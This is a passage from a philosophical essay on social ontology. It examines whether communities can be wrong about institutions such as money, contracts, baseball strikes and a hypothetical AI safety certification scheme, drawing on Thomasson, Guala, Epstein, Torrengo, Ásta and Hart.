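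This seems the best of the five replies, and it fits Mäki's point that the rule about the Bureau's bills is a rule about a currency. If it is correct, however, Guala is right about the general kind, because nothing protects the islanders from error about what money is. They are protected only from error about the local kind, as Thomasson holds, and that is still infallibilism in Guala's sense. The reply also relies on a distinction between types of institution and their tokens, such as money in general and the euro. Guala uses this distinction to argue that marriage can admit same-sex couples and remain the same institution. Hauswald (2018), in *Institution Types and Institution Tokens*, argues that the distinction faces several difficulties that Guala's book does not sufficiently address. His topics include what institutional terms mean at the different levels.

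The other reply that Mäkelä and colleagues develop accepts the dependence but denies that it makes institutions unreal. Guala defines X as ontologically dependent on Y if, necessarily, Y holds whenever X does. A person belongs to one of Hacking's interactive kinds only if someone represents her as belonging to it, because otherwise the classification could not affect her. So by Guala's definition, interactive kinds depend ontologically on representations. He must either count institutional kinds as real too or stop counting interactive kinds as real.

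This objection succeeds against the definition, and Mason's example of marriage and the number two had already shown that such definitions are too weak. It is less successful against Guala's view, because he can tighten the definition. He does so in his 2014 article by counting only attitudes that specify what makes something a K. A patient may respond to a diagnosis even though nobody's attitude towards her specifies what the illness consists in.

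Mäkelä and colleagues argue more convincingly that acceptance can be a necessary part of what money is and still causally support it. Guala seems to think the necessity rules out a causal story. But it is also necessary that every effect has a cause, and nobody concludes that causes don't produce their effects. They also quote Mäki's remark that scientific realism requires things to be independent of science, not of minds. Money would fail that test only if economists' theories created it.

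Thomasson herself replies by accepting infallibilism and denying that it prevents science from studying institutions. Mäkelä and colleagues discuss this reply only briefly, but it is stronger than they suggest. Guala uses "real" both for kinds that are independent of our representations and for kinds that support inductive inference, and he argues that a kind can't support such inferences if it depends on representations in the wrong way. EP1 gives little reason to think so. It guarantees the islanders the truth of "whole shells are money here", but nobody could infer Gresham's law from that, and an economist studying the island would still have nearly everything to find out.

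The remaining reply describes social ontology as what the philosopher P. F. Strawson called descriptive metaphysics, the study of how people in fact think about the world. That study may well be worth doing, but the reply doesn't block the argument because it doesn't challenge Guala's conclusion about science.

Mäkelä and colleagues also argue that Guala's own account requires collective acceptance. Nothing about the colour red means "stop", so drivers must have given it that meaning before it can coordinate them. Similarly, paper can't serve as payment by its physical nature alone, so people who intentionally pay with it must be able to represent it as having that function. Mäkelä and colleagues think Guala offers a false choice between accepting a correct theory of money and merely behaving as a rule requires. They argue that there is a modest kind of acceptance between the two, which a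 theorist can attribute to people from what they do, even if they are not conscious of it.

Guala could probably agree that users of money need some such representation, since "Others will take this paper from me" is one, and expectations of that sort sustain the equilibria in his account. But modest acceptance is of little use to an infallibilist. If people can accept a rule without being aware of it and while sincerely describing their practice in some other way, then accepting a truth about money hardly shows that they know anything about it. Weakening the requirements for acceptance makes it easier to prove that institutions need it, but also makes it less of a safeguard against error.

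### Cigarettes and one-cent coins

Thomasson can accept everything Guala writes about Gresham's law and still say that the law describes money's effects, not its nature. One test is whether something would still be money without the feature. On an island where nobody saved anything, full and clipped coins would circulate equally, so Gresham's law would fail, but the coins would still be money. This suggests the law describes an effect. Serving as a medium of exchange is a better candidate for part of money's nature, but it isn't hidden, since almost everybody knows money is for buying things.

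This is awkward for Guala, because the features plausibly part of money's nature are familiar, and the ones people overlook are plausibly its effects. His best response is to return to the idle shells. The islanders might know what money is for and still be wrong about which of their goods serves that purpose. If that is possible, they can be wrong about a sufficient condition, and EP1 is false.

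*Money on My Mind* (Guala, Noyes and Keil, 2025) describes two real cases in which a thing's function may not match what people recognize it as. In one, prisons ban cash, so prisoners trade in cigarettes, postage stamps or packets of ramen. If the prisoners all said that there was no money inside, only cigarettes, Guala would still say that cigarettes were their money. Thomasson would have to disagree if she went by what the prisoners say. But a non-smoker who cuts somebody's hair for ten cigarettes because he can buy soup with them is in practice accepting cigarettes as payment. If most prisoners do the same, Thomasson can say that cigarettes are money there, and she and Guala would agree that the prisoners have misdescribed their own practice.

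The prisoners' reasons for taking the cigarettes matter here. Vooys and Dick compare three groups who hand over gold for goods in outwardly identical ways. The first values gold for what it will buy, the second wants it for jewellery, fountain-pen nibs and teeth, and the third regards it as a lucky gift from the gods that politeness requires them to repay. They argue that only the first group has money, but Guala must say that all three do because he looks only at what the gold does. By the same reasoning, if every prisoner took cigarettes only to smoke them, the trade would be barter.

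The objection is a little unfair to Guala, whose account includes people's expectations about what others will accept. But the third group may also expect goods in return for gold, so expectations alone don't exclude it. The second group also might not behave like the first, since people who want gold only for pen nibs would stop taking it once they had enough. Vooys and Dick don't show that Thomasson is right either. They require people to think the thing they exchange is worth having for what it will buy, but not to accept a rule about what counts as money.

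One-cent euro coins are the reverse case, because people recognise them as money but rarely pay with them. On Thomasson's view they are money, since they meet the accepted conditions. Guala could agree, because a one-cent coin can still pay for something and belongs to a currency that works. The two views would differ if every shop and bank refused the coins while the law still listed them and everybody still called them money. It would then be natural to say that the coins were legal tender but no longer worked as money.

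If so, the answer depends on which kind we have in mind. Legal tender is a status that a coin has because people accept the laws that confer it, and the coin keeps that status even if shopkeepers refuse it. A medium of exchange has a function, and people can't make an object perform a function just by agreeing that it does. "Money" covers both kinds, which may be why people's intuitions about these cases waver. "Certified safe" is a status, like legal tender.

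### What people classify as money

Guala and colleagues ran four studies of which features people use to classify things as money. They recruited about 200 people for each task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

The 195 people who completed Study 1 read about "post-America", a society that has collapsed and no longer uses dollar bills. Its people trade in either cigarettes or shells and later switch from one to the other. Participants rated their agreement with "This is money" from 1 to 6 (midpoint 3.5). Cigarettes or shells in current use averaged 4.48, and those out of use averaged 1.62. The defunct dollar bills averaged 3.75, but most participants chose an end of the scale, with about 28% choosing 1 and 37% choosing 6. Of those who denied that the bills were money, 94% said that the cigarettes or shells in use were money, compared with only 58% of those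 who said that the bills were money.

As a check that they had understood the story, participants also rated the statement "This counts as money in post-America". The dollar bills averaged only 1.57. Many people therefore thought the bills were money but did not *count* as money. Smith drew the same distinction against Searle with his fake dollars in Albania.

People might have called the bills money only because dollars are so familiar. Study 2, with 206 participants, therefore used an invented island whose people first pay with X-shaped pieces of metal called "kayan" and then switch to shells. The results were similar, with the shells averaging 4.32 and the abandoned metal 3.68. Across the two studies, roughly 40% of participants went only by an object's current position in society, 25% only by its makers' intentions, and 30% by both. Neither training in economics nor any other personal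 characteristic the researchers checked predicted the answers.

Study 3 bears most directly on the dispute, because it separates recognition from function. Each of 198 people judged eight objects, which covered every combination of three factors. The descriptions stated whether local norms and the government stipulate that the object is a mode of payment (recognition), whether people in practice trade it for goods and services (function), and whether somebody originally made it as a mode of payment (history). One object, a 500-dollar bill from the 1930s, had only the history property. The table gives the average answers to "Are these objects money?" for objects with one or two of the three properties.

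| Recognised as payment | Used as payment | Made as payment | Average rating (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | 3.86 |
| no | yes | no | 3.17 |
| no | no | yes | 3.07 |
| no | yes | yes | 4.17 |
| yes | no | yes | 5.09 |
| yes | yes | no | 5.15 |

On average, recognition raised the rating by 2.03 points, function by 1.22 and history by 1.14. Only recognition brought an object above the midpoint on its own, and only slightly. Cigarettes in a prison where nobody recognises them as money belong in the second row, which has a rating of 3.17. One-cent coins, which a mint made as money, belong in the fifth, which has a rating of 5.09. In both test cases, the average answer is closer to an acceptance theory than to functionalism.

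However, a statistical search for people with similar answers found two groups that the averages obscure. The larger group, 58% of participants, judged that use as a medium of exchange was not enough to make something money, while the other 42% judged that it was. The two groups answered the remaining questions similarly.

In Study 4, 195 people each listed three properties of money, and others evaluated the 20 most common answers. Physical properties such as being green or made of paper came up about 38% more often than social ones such as being a medium of exchange, but people considered the social properties more central to money. In a version with fixed answers, 96% agreed that a dollar bill is a medium of exchange *because* it is money, and 61% agreed that it is green because it is money. Participants mostly attributed the social properties to the community's current rules and practices,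 and the physical ones to the decisions of whoever created the bills.

Guala and colleagues acknowledge that what these results show about money itself depends on which theory is correct. If people's classifications help to make things money, a survey of them can be direct evidence about what money is. If money is whatever performs a certain function, the survey is evidence only about people's concepts, so Guala can consistently remain a functionalist even though recognition had the largest effect in his own experiment.

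The results don't clearly support Thomasson either. EP1 protects a community's acceptance of its own rules, but participants in the first two studies judged the money of imaginary communities. Study 3 is more relevant because it concerned payment in America, but its descriptions contrast what norms and the government stipulate with what people do. If accepting something as payment is a matter of practice, people who regularly trade an object for goods have already accepted it, even if nobody has stipulated anything. Some of the 42% may have reasoned this way. The two groups might then disagree about how a community accepts something, not about whether acceptance matters.

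The split is a problem for anyone who claims that a community accepts one particular condition for being money. If a group accepts a rule only when most of its members do, this sample does not accept that being used as payment is sufficient, so EP1 does not protect the 42% who think it is. It is also implausible that the general nature of money would change if another 10% of people changed their minds. However, participants agreed about objects that people both recognise and use. A community can accept that these two properties are *together* sufficient while disagreeing about each alone, and EP1 requires only one accepted sufficient condition.

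Such a split would not surprise Guala, because he holds that people can coordinate without sharing a theory of what they are doing. Someone from the 58% can sell a bicycle for cash to someone from the 42% without either noticing that they disagree about what money is.

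## Whether the creators are the public, the officials or the written rules

Someone who sells a bicycle for cash accepts that banknotes are money, but most people accept nothing so definite about company directors. They couldn't name a condition that is enough to make someone a director. Thomasson thinks that a group accepts a rule only if most of its members do. So if the group is the whole population, the "only if" half of DP1 implies that there are no company directors. This is awkward for creator authority, because there are directors, and their signatures bind companies.

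According to *Are Social Kinds Vague and Does It Matter?* (2026), it is widely assumed that collective attitudes determine what it takes to belong to a social kind. A defender of this assumption has to say whose attitudes determine what it takes to be a director or a certified product, or else identify something other than attitudes that does.

### Officials who accept the rule

The natural reply is that the group is smaller than the population. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela allows for this in his chapter of *On the Nature of Social and Institutional Reality*, edited by Lagerspetz, Ikäheimo and Kotkavirta (2001). In the simplest groups, everyone accepts the same thing, as when medieval Finns accepted squirrel fur as money. In more organised groups, often only the "operative" members jointly accept something, while the others tacitly accept it or go along. Tuomela's later paper *Collective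 acceptance, social institutions, and social reality* likewise bases institutions on acceptance by some members of a group. For company directors, the operative members would presumably be legislators, judges and registrars.

Tuomela distinguishes acceptance from belief. To accept a sentence for a group is roughly to be prepared to use it as a premise when acting as a member. A person can do this while privately thinking the sentence false, and Tuomela allows that even operative members may do so. Suppose a committee accepts that 1,000 clean requests and a signed report are enough for a model to be certified safe. One member votes with the rest but privately believes that no model is really certified until a doctor has read its answers. If the committee's acceptance creates the kind, her private belief is false and what she accepted in her official role is true.

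Tuomela's central principle resembles EP1. Let A_G(s) mean that group G collectively accepts the sentence s. Then, for the purposes of that group:

A_G(s) ↔ s

Under this principle, whatever the group accepts is correct for the group, and nothing of this sort is correct for the group unless the group accepts it. But acceptance makes a sentence objectively true only if the sentence's correctness is entirely up to the members. Members can make "Squirrel fur is money" objectively true by accepting it, but using "The stars determine our fate" as a premise, even for centuries, does not give the stars any influence.

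If officials are the creators, there can be directors after all, but only the officials have any protection from error, because everyone else has merely gone along with conditions they may never have heard of.

Epstein (2013), in *Social Objects Without Intentions*, concludes that even monetary theorists and bureaucrats don't agree on a constitutive rule for the money we actually have. The rule about the Bureau of Engraving and Printing leaves out most dollars, which are not printed bills. Banks create many of them by lending, and each bank keeps its own kind of records. Economists also disagree about whether banks exist mainly to match and take on risks or to gather information about firms, and the two views lead to different accounts of what money does.

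This is a good argument against the idea that the operative members know a complete rule for money. It is weaker against EP1, which needs only one accepted sufficient condition. Economists who disagree about bank deposits still agree that a genuine bill from the Bureau is a dollar. But in that case the experts' protection covers little besides banknotes.

Disagreement is harder to account for in law. Lagerspetz and colleagues credit the legal theorist Maria Cristina Redondo with a puzzle about rules whose validity legal experts dispute. If a rule is valid only because people share the belief that it is valid, a disputed rule seems to be either invalid or neither valid nor invalid. Yet the lawyers on both sides usually argue as if an answer already existed, and they look for it in statutes and judgments rather than in what other lawyers believe.

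### Laws and contracts that nobody has fully understood

In *Institutional Externalism*, Giuliano Torrengo argues that the contents of "enactments", his term for things like laws, contracts and declarations, determine institutional statuses, whatever people believe those contents to be.

Torrengo argues against what he calls the assumption of continuity, that shared attitudes determine complex institutions in the same way as they determine simple social arrangements. When four friends go camping and agree that two will pitch the tent, one will gather wood and one will cook, each has a role because all four recognise it. Torrengo is willing to grant this. But he argues that most people could say little about the powers of a chief executive, or about what they agreed to when they last updated their music software. Their beliefs, if they have any, are too vague to determine such detailed statuses.

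Torrengo thinks the answer that people defer to experts who know the details might work for permanent residents, where certain officials decide who counts. It is much less plausible for a long online agreement, since it is unclear who the experts would be or what attitude they have towards everyone who clicks on it. A general disposition to defer to somebody can't explain how chief executives and software licences differ, because the same disposition lies behind both.

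Torrengo proposes two theses instead:

- **Institutional Realism:** facts about which institutional things exist hold partly because of facts about people and events, and partly because of facts about enactments.
- **Content Deference:** in institutional settings, people share the intention to treat enactments as valid if they result from an established procedure, and to let them settle what is binding.

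Suppose a woman moves money between two accounts in a way that tax law forbids. According to Institutional Realism, she has committed a tax crime because of what she did and what the law contains, even if nobody has a belief about transfers of that type. According to Content Deference, the law binds her because people defer to whatever the established lawmaking procedure produces. A marriage usually involves two enactments: the couple's ceremony and signing of a certificate, and the marital law that determines what the signing does.

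Deference of this kind doesn't require approval. A driver who thinks an officer fined him by mistake will try to have the fine dismissed. Torrengo says protesting would be pointless if the driver thought the fine invalid. That seems wrong, since people often appeal against a fine because they think it invalid. But such a driver still relies on the appeal procedure to settle the matter, which is enough for Torrengo's point.

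Torrengo's most useful example for the question of error is a typing mistake. I promise to pay you 5 euros, and we agree that a written note will be binding. We both think the note reads "5,00 euros", but it reads "500 euros". Between friends, the debt is still 5 euros. But if the note is part of an institutional procedure, he thinks we can't change the obligation without first taking some further step to change the text, and until then we are both wrong about what I owe.

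Torrengo also imagines that team A wins a football match 3–1 but everyone comes to believe that team B won. Thomasson's view allows this error because it is about a particular instance. Contracts are more of a problem for her, because all the parties can be wrong about which acts the contract requires. Torrengo thinks that Thomasson is wrong to rule out massive error about complex institutional kinds, and suspects that she relies on the assumption of continuity.

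She has an answer, though an expensive one. She dealt with Hart's worry about contracts by building judges and precedents into the accepted condition, and she could do the same with enactments. Let Ex mean that x meets whatever conditions the enactments in force lay down as sufficient for being a K. If people accept that anything of this sort is a K, then EP1 gives:

A(∀y(Ey → Ky)) → ∀x(Ex → Kx)

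So the group is right that whatever meets the enacted conditions is a K, and Torrengo's view is therefore compatible with EP1. But concluding that "1,000 clean requests and a signature are enough" requires a further premise about what the enactments contain, and EP1 doesn't protect that premise. This leaves Thomasson's guarantee uncomfortably close to the tautology about gold and future experts that she dismissed. The guarantee isn't quite empty, because people could have deferred to a king or an oracle instead of a statute, but they can learn from it only where to look for the conditions.

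Everyone who consults the written rules could misread them, including the committee that wrote them. Suppose the certification standard requires 1,000 requests, and an annex defines a "request" as a conversation of at least ten messages. The committee copied the annex from an older standard and forgot about the definition, and every developer and reviewer has since tested models with single messages. If the text alone fixes the pass conditions, no model has ever met them, and everyone is wrong about what the scheme requires. Creator authority then protects nobody from error about the pass conditions.

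One might object that a text means something only because people use its words in certain ways. Torrengo recognises that requiring every text to get its meaning from another text would lead to a regress. He avoids this by limiting his theory to institutional settings and allowing that informal practices may rest on shared attitudes alone. So perhaps English speakers can't all be wrong about what "message" means, but they can still all overlook the annex.

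A better objection is that the result is hard to believe. If reviewers had counted single messages for twenty years and courts had upheld the certificates, most lawyers would hesitate to conclude that no model had ever been certified. They might say that the practice had become part of the rule. An account that allows for this must accept that something besides the text can help put a rule in force.

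### What puts a rule in force and what satisfies it

Epstein illustrates his distinction between grounds and anchors in *Replies to Guala and Gallotti* with kosher food. Suppose the clergy declare that meat is kosher if it doesn't come from a pig and the animal was slaughtered in a certain way. The animal's species and how it was slaughtered are among the grounds of the fact that this piece of meat is kosher. The clergy's declarations are among the anchors, which make those the relevant grounds. If God's decree sets the conditions instead, the anchor is different but the grounds are the same.

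Epstein objects that Thomasson conflates the two by including acceptance in the rule. He imagines a treasure hunter in nineteenth-century West Africa, where cowry shells are money. She can correctly map the money lying on the seabed. She can also dream of a planet made entirely of cowries, where she is alone and rich. Nobody on that planet accepts anything about cowries, but the shells meet the conditions her own society put in force. If Epstein is right, the "only if" half of DP1 is false as a claim about all possible worlds. This argument does not affect EP1, because its derivation uses only the "if" half.

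His account of anchors is a bigger problem for creator authority. He lists possible anchors in order of how much thought they require, from explicit agreement and collective acceptance of a rule, through the intentions of a few individuals whose practices spread, to mere regularities in what people do. To show that people can follow rules they don't know, he cites a study of an American high school where sociologists found taboos about sexual partners that the students had never put into words. If regularities anchor such a rule, it can hold without anyone having accepted it, and then EP1 doesn't apply.

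Laws are somewhere in the middle. Epstein says that statutes, judges' interpretations and the record in the legal code, among other things, anchor American criminal law. So a legislator may know the wording of a statute perfectly and still be wrong about the law because a judge has interpreted it differently, and a judge can be wrong because she has missed an amendment. In the case of the forgotten annex, if court rulings and established practice are among the anchors, single messages may be enough after all, in which case the careful reader who has just discovered the definition is wrong. Adding anchors makes the law depend less on a forgotten sentence, but harder for any one person to know.

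In *Epstein on Anchors and Grounds*, Guala welcomes Epstein's distinction between grounds and anchors but thinks that Epstein finds too many kinds of each because he confuses types with tokens. The dollar and the Roman sestertius have different grounds, but for Guala they are two tokens of one type, money, whose grounds are always its functions. He suggests that there is also only one kind of anchor for tokens and one for types. The conditions for being a dollar stay in force because they help people predict one another's behaviour and coordinate, while causal mechanisms hold the functions of money together.

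Epstein replies that the dollar is itself a type and the bill in his wallet is a token of it, just as the line "a a b a b" contains five tokens of two types of letter. He agrees that dollars, euros and money are three kinds, each with its own conditions, so he sees no dispute about grounds. But he disagrees that all rules come into force in the same one or two ways. Guala's theory requires marriage to solve some general coordination problem, and Epstein doubts that marriage solves the same problem in every culture.

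Epstein seems right about types and tokens, and his legal examples make it plausible that anchors vary. Guala could answer that statutes and judgments matter only because they shape people's expectations. But this answer would not support the officials' authority, because if the rule in force is whichever one people coordinate on, a minister who has read only the statute may be wrong about what that rule is.

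### Legislature, committee, firm and label

In a larger version of the certification scheme, the legislature passes an act under which a model counts as certified safe if it meets a standards body's published standard and an accredited firm signs the report. Actual AI statutes are more complicated. The standards body's committee, rather than the legislature, sets the pass condition at 1,000 requests without harmful output. The firm runs the test and signs the report, and the public sees a green label.

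The legislators have accepted that whatever meets the published standard and has the firm's signature is certified safe. Under EP1, they can't be wrong about that, but a legislator can still be wrong in thinking that the standard demands a million requests.

The committee has a stronger claim to protection, because its members chose the number. But suppose they vote for 1,000 requests and a typing error makes the published standard read 100. If their joint acceptance fixes the condition, a model that has passed only 100 requests isn't certified safe, even if a firm has signed. If the text fixes it, the model is certified safe until the body issues a correction, and the whole committee is wrong about its own standard. On Epstein's view, the answer may depend on whether courts read obvious misprints as corrected. A scheme has good reason to let the text prevail, because developers can consult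 only what the body has published. But such a scheme protects the committee's beliefs only while the text matches what the members think they agreed.

The firm applies conditions that others set, so its engineers can misread them like anyone else. If the standard left the firm to define "harmful", the firm would set part of the conditions and have a creator's authority over that part.

Patients and hospitals see only the label, a status indicator that shows at most that the model has the status. They go along with the scheme, so in one sense they belong to the group that maintains it. But they accept only that a model is certified safe if the responsible people have followed the rules, whatever the rules are. If the entire public believed that a green label means doctors have tried the model on patients, they would all be wrong, because neither the act nor the standard makes certification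 depend on what the public believes. To find out the pass conditions, they would have to investigate, as a foreign regulator would, and even then they would know only what certification requires, not whether the model is safe.

Such a widespread attitude could perhaps create a status of its own. If every hospital and patient accepted that any model with a green label counts as "ward-ready", they could not be wrong that labelled models are ward-ready in that sense, but a model with a forged label would be ward-ready too.

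## Final decisions, borderline cases and mistakes about single instances

A green label can be genuine even if it rests on a mistake. In the certification scheme, the answer to request 612 was a poison recipe in a foreign language, but the reviewer misread it and the accredited body signed the report. EP1 protects the belief that a clean test and a signature are enough for certification. It doesn't settle whether *this* model is certified, which depends on how far an official's verdict can determine the status of a single thing.

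### Kinds that need a verdict on each member

Khalidi sorts social kinds by asking whether the kind depends on people's attitudes towards it, and whether each instance depends on people's attitudes towards that instance. Recession and racism don't depend on either sort of attitude. Money and war need attitudes towards the kind but not towards every instance. Permanent residents and prime ministers need both. Pericles led Athens for decades, but Khalidi says he was a prime minister only figuratively, because the office didn't exist and nobody had selected him for it.

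Suppose a border skirmish drags on without any declaration of war, and historians later conclude from the troops, casualties and duration that it was a war. Khalidi thinks they could be right even if nobody considered it a war at the time. He also thinks people can be wrong when they all agree on what an event is. Searle imagined a cocktail party for the whole of Paris that gets so out of hand that more people are killed than at the Battle of Austerlitz, and claimed that it is still a cocktail party and not a war, because that is what people think it is. Khalidi replies that a judge might correctly conclude that it was a brawl, even if every guest disagreed, because what happened that night matters as well as what the guests call it.

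Officials have more power over permanent residence. They apply conditions, such as having no criminal record, and they can get the facts wrong. Khalidi says that if they wrongly believe that a woman has a record, their belief usually still determines whether she is a permanent resident.

The example supports officials' authority less than it seems to, because it involves a *refusal*. If official approval is a condition for residence, anyone refused approval is not a resident, even if the refusal was a mistake. This doesn't settle whether an applicant becomes a resident when officials overlook a real conviction. A scheme can treat approval as necessary but not sufficient, and then approving the applicant by mistake would not make them a resident.

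Khalidi seems to want officials to have the stronger power, but this fits badly with another of his examples. He says that if a legislature required permanent residents to be able to swim 100 metres underwater, all permanent residents there would have that ability. But if officials' decisions settle who is a resident even when they are mistaken, an examiner might pass someone who can't swim, and that person would still be a permanent resident.

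Thomasson's condition for something to be a contract is that judges following the rules *would* regard it as one, which suggests the weaker power. She writes "would be" instead of "has been" to allow for what Hart calls the timeless nature of judicial rulings. On this wording, a judge who departs from the rules does not turn anything into a contract.

### An umpire who misjudges a pitch

The philosopher Ásta holds that officials have the stronger power in *Categories We Live By* (2018), and her main illustration comes from baseball. Under the rules, a pitch the batter does not swing at is a strike if it passes through the strike zone, a region above home plate, and a "ball" otherwise. According to Ásta, if the umpire, the official who judges pitches, calls a strike on a pitch that passed a hand's breadth outside the zone, the pitch is a strike.

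She calls her theory conferralism because it treats social properties as conferred by people. Describing such a property means saying who confers it, by what attitude or act, under what circumstances, and which "base property" they are trying to track. In *The Stability of Social Categories*, Roth (2021) describes social categories on this view as inventions that people project onto the world, but which are still related to base properties. In baseball, the umpire confers the property of being a strike by making the call, and the base property is the ball's path through the zone. The pitch counts as a strike because he takes the ball to have passed through the zone, whether or not it did.

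There is a good case for this, because all of a strike's effects in the game follow from the umpire's call. After a third called strike, the batter goes back to the bench and the scorebook records the strikeout. If the ball's path alone made a pitch a strike, then whenever the umpire misjudged a pitch, the game would depend only on the call and not on whether the pitch was a strike. Ásta also rejects a comparison with smells. A smell is nauseating if it causes nausea in people, but a pitch through the zone doesn't automatically cause a call of "strike", because the umpire may fail to see where it went.

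Thomasson's principles don't determine whether people accept the umpire's call or passing through the zone as sufficient for a strike. If people accept the umpire's call alone as sufficient, EP1 guarantees that every pitch he calls a strike is one. If they instead accept passing through the zone as sufficient, EP1 guarantees that every pitch through the zone is a strike. Even if they accept the umpire's call, he can still be wrong about whether the ball passed through the zone.

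An umpire's authority also has limits. *Umpires as Legal Realists*, an article comparing umpires with judges, gives two examples. An umpire cannot give a batter four strikes before calling him out, an example borrowed from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, and he cannot call an out at second base if there is no play there. So an umpire can decide whether a particular pitch is a strike, but not how many strikes make an out. If he thinks the number is four, he is wrong about the rules of baseball.

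### Final but not infallible

Hart gives the classic reply to this way of thinking in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He imagines people who play a game without a scorer and apply the scoring rule themselves as best they can. Later they appoint a scorer and agree that his rulings are final. This ends their arguments, since the players' own opinions about the score no longer have any official effect. But the scoring rule hasn't changed, and the scorer's job is to apply it. If he overlooks a goal, his ruling stands even though it is wrong. Anyone who says that the score is whatever the scorer says it is has confused finality with infallibility.

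Hart then describes a game in which the statement would be true, "scorer's discretion", whose only rule is that the scorer decides. This scorer can't make a mistake, because there is nothing for him to get right. The players can guess what he will say, but they can't work out the score for themselves. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* notes that Hart accepts some judicial discretion but denies that judges have so much that law becomes this kind of game. Hart also accepts that an ordinary game can turn into scorer's discretion if the scorer ignores the scoring rule often enough and the players keep accepting his rulings.

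On 2 June 2010, Armando Galarraga of the Detroit Tigers had retired the first 26 batters and needed one more out for a perfect game. The first-base umpire, Jim Joyce, called the next runner safe. NHPR's *Nobody's Perfect* recounts that Joyce admitted after the game that the call was wrong and apologised to Galarraga. The call still stood, which fits Hart's view that a ruling can be both final and wrong. In the game of scorer's discretion, the scorer could not have made such a mistake.

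Joyce's apology is compatible with Ásta's account. Her umpires are trying to track a base property, and Joyce failed to do so, which is reason enough to apologise. So baseball as she describes it is not scorer's discretion either. She and Hart can agree about where the ball and the runner were, what the umpire said, what followed from it and whether he misjudged the play.

Hart and Ásta disagree about what the word "strike" stands for. If the umpire calls a wide pitch a strike and a spectator shouts "That was no strike!", Hart would count her remark as true, while Ásta would have to count it as false or take it to mean that the umpire shouldn't have called the pitch a strike. They also disagree about the pitch's status before the call. On Hart's view, the pitch already is or isn't a strike, and the umpire tries to say which. On Ásta's view, the umpire tries to judge where the ball went, and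 the pitch becomes a strike when he calls it one.

Much of this is a dispute about words. Someone who spoke only of "called strikes" and "pitches through the zone" could describe every game completely. But the two views give different accounts of reform. Suppose a league lets teams appeal to cameras that track the ball. On Hart's view, the league has found a better way to apply an old rule, while on Ásta's it has changed who or what confers the property of being a strike. NHPR points out that if a game's own practice determines such things, then changing the basic character of the practice changes what it is for something to be a ball or a strike. Hart's description seems better here, because the league bought the cameras to correct umpires' mistakes about strikes. Ásta's view better explains why a player should care about the call even when he knows it was mistaken.

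### When a reviewer misreads the test

A certification scheme can treat the misread answer to request 612 in two ways. Suppose the accredited body signs the certificate in March, a hospital buys the model in April, and a translator discovers the poison recipe in June.

Under the first practice, the certificate is void from the start. A model is certified safe only if it really met the pass conditions, and this one didn't, because it gave a harmful output. The body, the hospital and the public were all wrong about its status from March to June, and the hospital unknowingly bought an uncertified model. The signature is necessary and is good evidence of a clean test, but it can't make up for the missing condition. Many legal systems treat bigamy the same way. If the groom already has a wife, the ceremony produces no marriage, even if the registrar didn't know about her.

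Under the second practice, the certificate is valid until somebody withdraws it. A model with a signed report that nobody has withdrawn counts as having met the pass conditions, even if it hasn't met them. So the model was certified safe from March to June, and everyone who thought so was right. People who thought it had given no harmful output in the test were still wrong about this instance, as they would be under the first practice, but here their error didn't affect the certificate.

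So the second practice better protects people from error about which models are certified, but it makes the certificate less informative. Suppose a body has signed 100 reports and its reviewers have misread two of the tests. If the faulty certificates are void, 98 of the models are certified. A buyer can then infer from a model's being certified that its test was clean, but she can't be sure that her model is one of the 98. If the certificates are valid until withdrawn, all 100 models are certified, so she can be sure that hers is, but she can't infer from this that its test was clean. Under either practice, if she knows only that her model has a signed report, she should be at most 98% confident that it gave no harmful output in the test.

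In the second practice the signature confers the status, but this does not prove Ásta right. The body withdraws the certificate because the reviewer misread an answer, and he could misread it only if there was a correct way to read it. If the body could sign or withdraw certificates as it pleased, a withdrawal would be a change of mind rather than the correction of a mistake. The reviewer is more like Hart's scorer, except that his ruling is provisional. Someone must eventually make the final decision about request 612, and that person may also misread the language.

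The body may also follow a mixed practice and withdraw the certificate in June with effect from March. Hart can say that the later ruling corrects the earlier one. This practice is harder for Ásta to explain. She could say that the June decision confers a new status for the purposes of fines and refunds. But if the signature made the model certified in March, it is hard to see how a June decision could make people who called it certified in April wrong. The statute behind a real certificate may provide for any of these practices.

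### Vague kinds and infallible access

The reviewer missed the correct verdict on request 612, but other answers may not have one. For example, if an answer lists the ingredients of a poison but not the quantities, careful reviewers may disagree about whether it is harmful even though none of them has misread it.

Even baseball has such cases. U.S. Chief Justice John Roberts compared judges to umpires, and his critics objected that judges do not mechanically report clear truths. *Calling Balls and Strikes* (2026) argues that both sides are wrong about umpires, because calling a pitch requires interpretation. Clear rules shape the call, but so do shared practices and unwritten principles about how people ought to play the game. If so, an umpire whose call differs from the camera's reading has not always misjudged the pitch.

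Hart also allows for this, since he thinks a rule has a core of settled meaning and an unclear edge where the official has to choose. In the postscript to the second edition of his book, which *Hart on Judicial Discretion* quotes, he still holds that judges have a "limited law-creating discretion" in cases the law leaves open. Hart and Ásta therefore nearly agree about cases at the edge of a rule, where the official has no existing answer to get wrong.

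Borderline cases also bear on the claim, stronger than EP1, that the people who make a social kind have infallible access to its extension, the set of things that belong to it. They can't have such access if the kind is vague, and deferring to experts doesn't solve the problem.

The cowry shells can show why. Lay out a row of 1,000 shells. The first is whole, each one after it has lost a grain more than its neighbour, and the last is a mere fragment. The islanders accept that whole shells are money. They are sure about both ends of the row, but they hesitate over shell 400. Let B(…) mean "the islanders believe that …". Infallible access would require at least this:

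∀x [(Kx → B(Kx)) ∧ (¬Kx → B(¬Kx))]

If every shell in the row either is money or isn't, then by this formula the islanders have the right belief about each one. The kind would then have a sharp boundary, and they could point to the exact shell where it falls. If instead shell 400 is neither definitely money nor definitely not money, there is no fact about its status for them to know, so their infallible access covers only the clear cases.

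Suppose they appoint a jeweller to decide. If she has the same idea of a whole shell as everyone else, she will hesitate too. If she rules that a shell is whole when it has lost less than 5% of its weight, and everybody defers to her, she has replaced the vague kind with a more precise one, so this is not an example of infallible access to a vague kind. Even under the new rule, she could misread her scales and misjudge a particular shell.

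This argument may seem to threaten accounts on which people help to make social kinds that are vague. In *Three sources of social indeterminacy*, Brännmark (2023) starts from how inarticulate people are about institutions. An ordinary person asked what an institution is will probably give a few examples. If people's ideas help to make social things what they are, and those ideas are messy, the social things will presumably be messy too. He thinks this applies even on Guala's account, because people's understanding of an institution guides their behaviour. He leaves open whether the vagueness is in the world or only in how we represent it. The philosopher David Lewis called the view that vagueness is a matter of language "the only intelligible account".

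Richardson (2024), in *Social construction and indeterminacy*, takes the firmer position that the indeterminacy is in the world itself. Richardson argues from social construction that if it is indeterminate how people construct part of the social world, that part is itself indeterminate. Arguments for this kind of indeterminacy usually start instead from puzzles like the row of shells.

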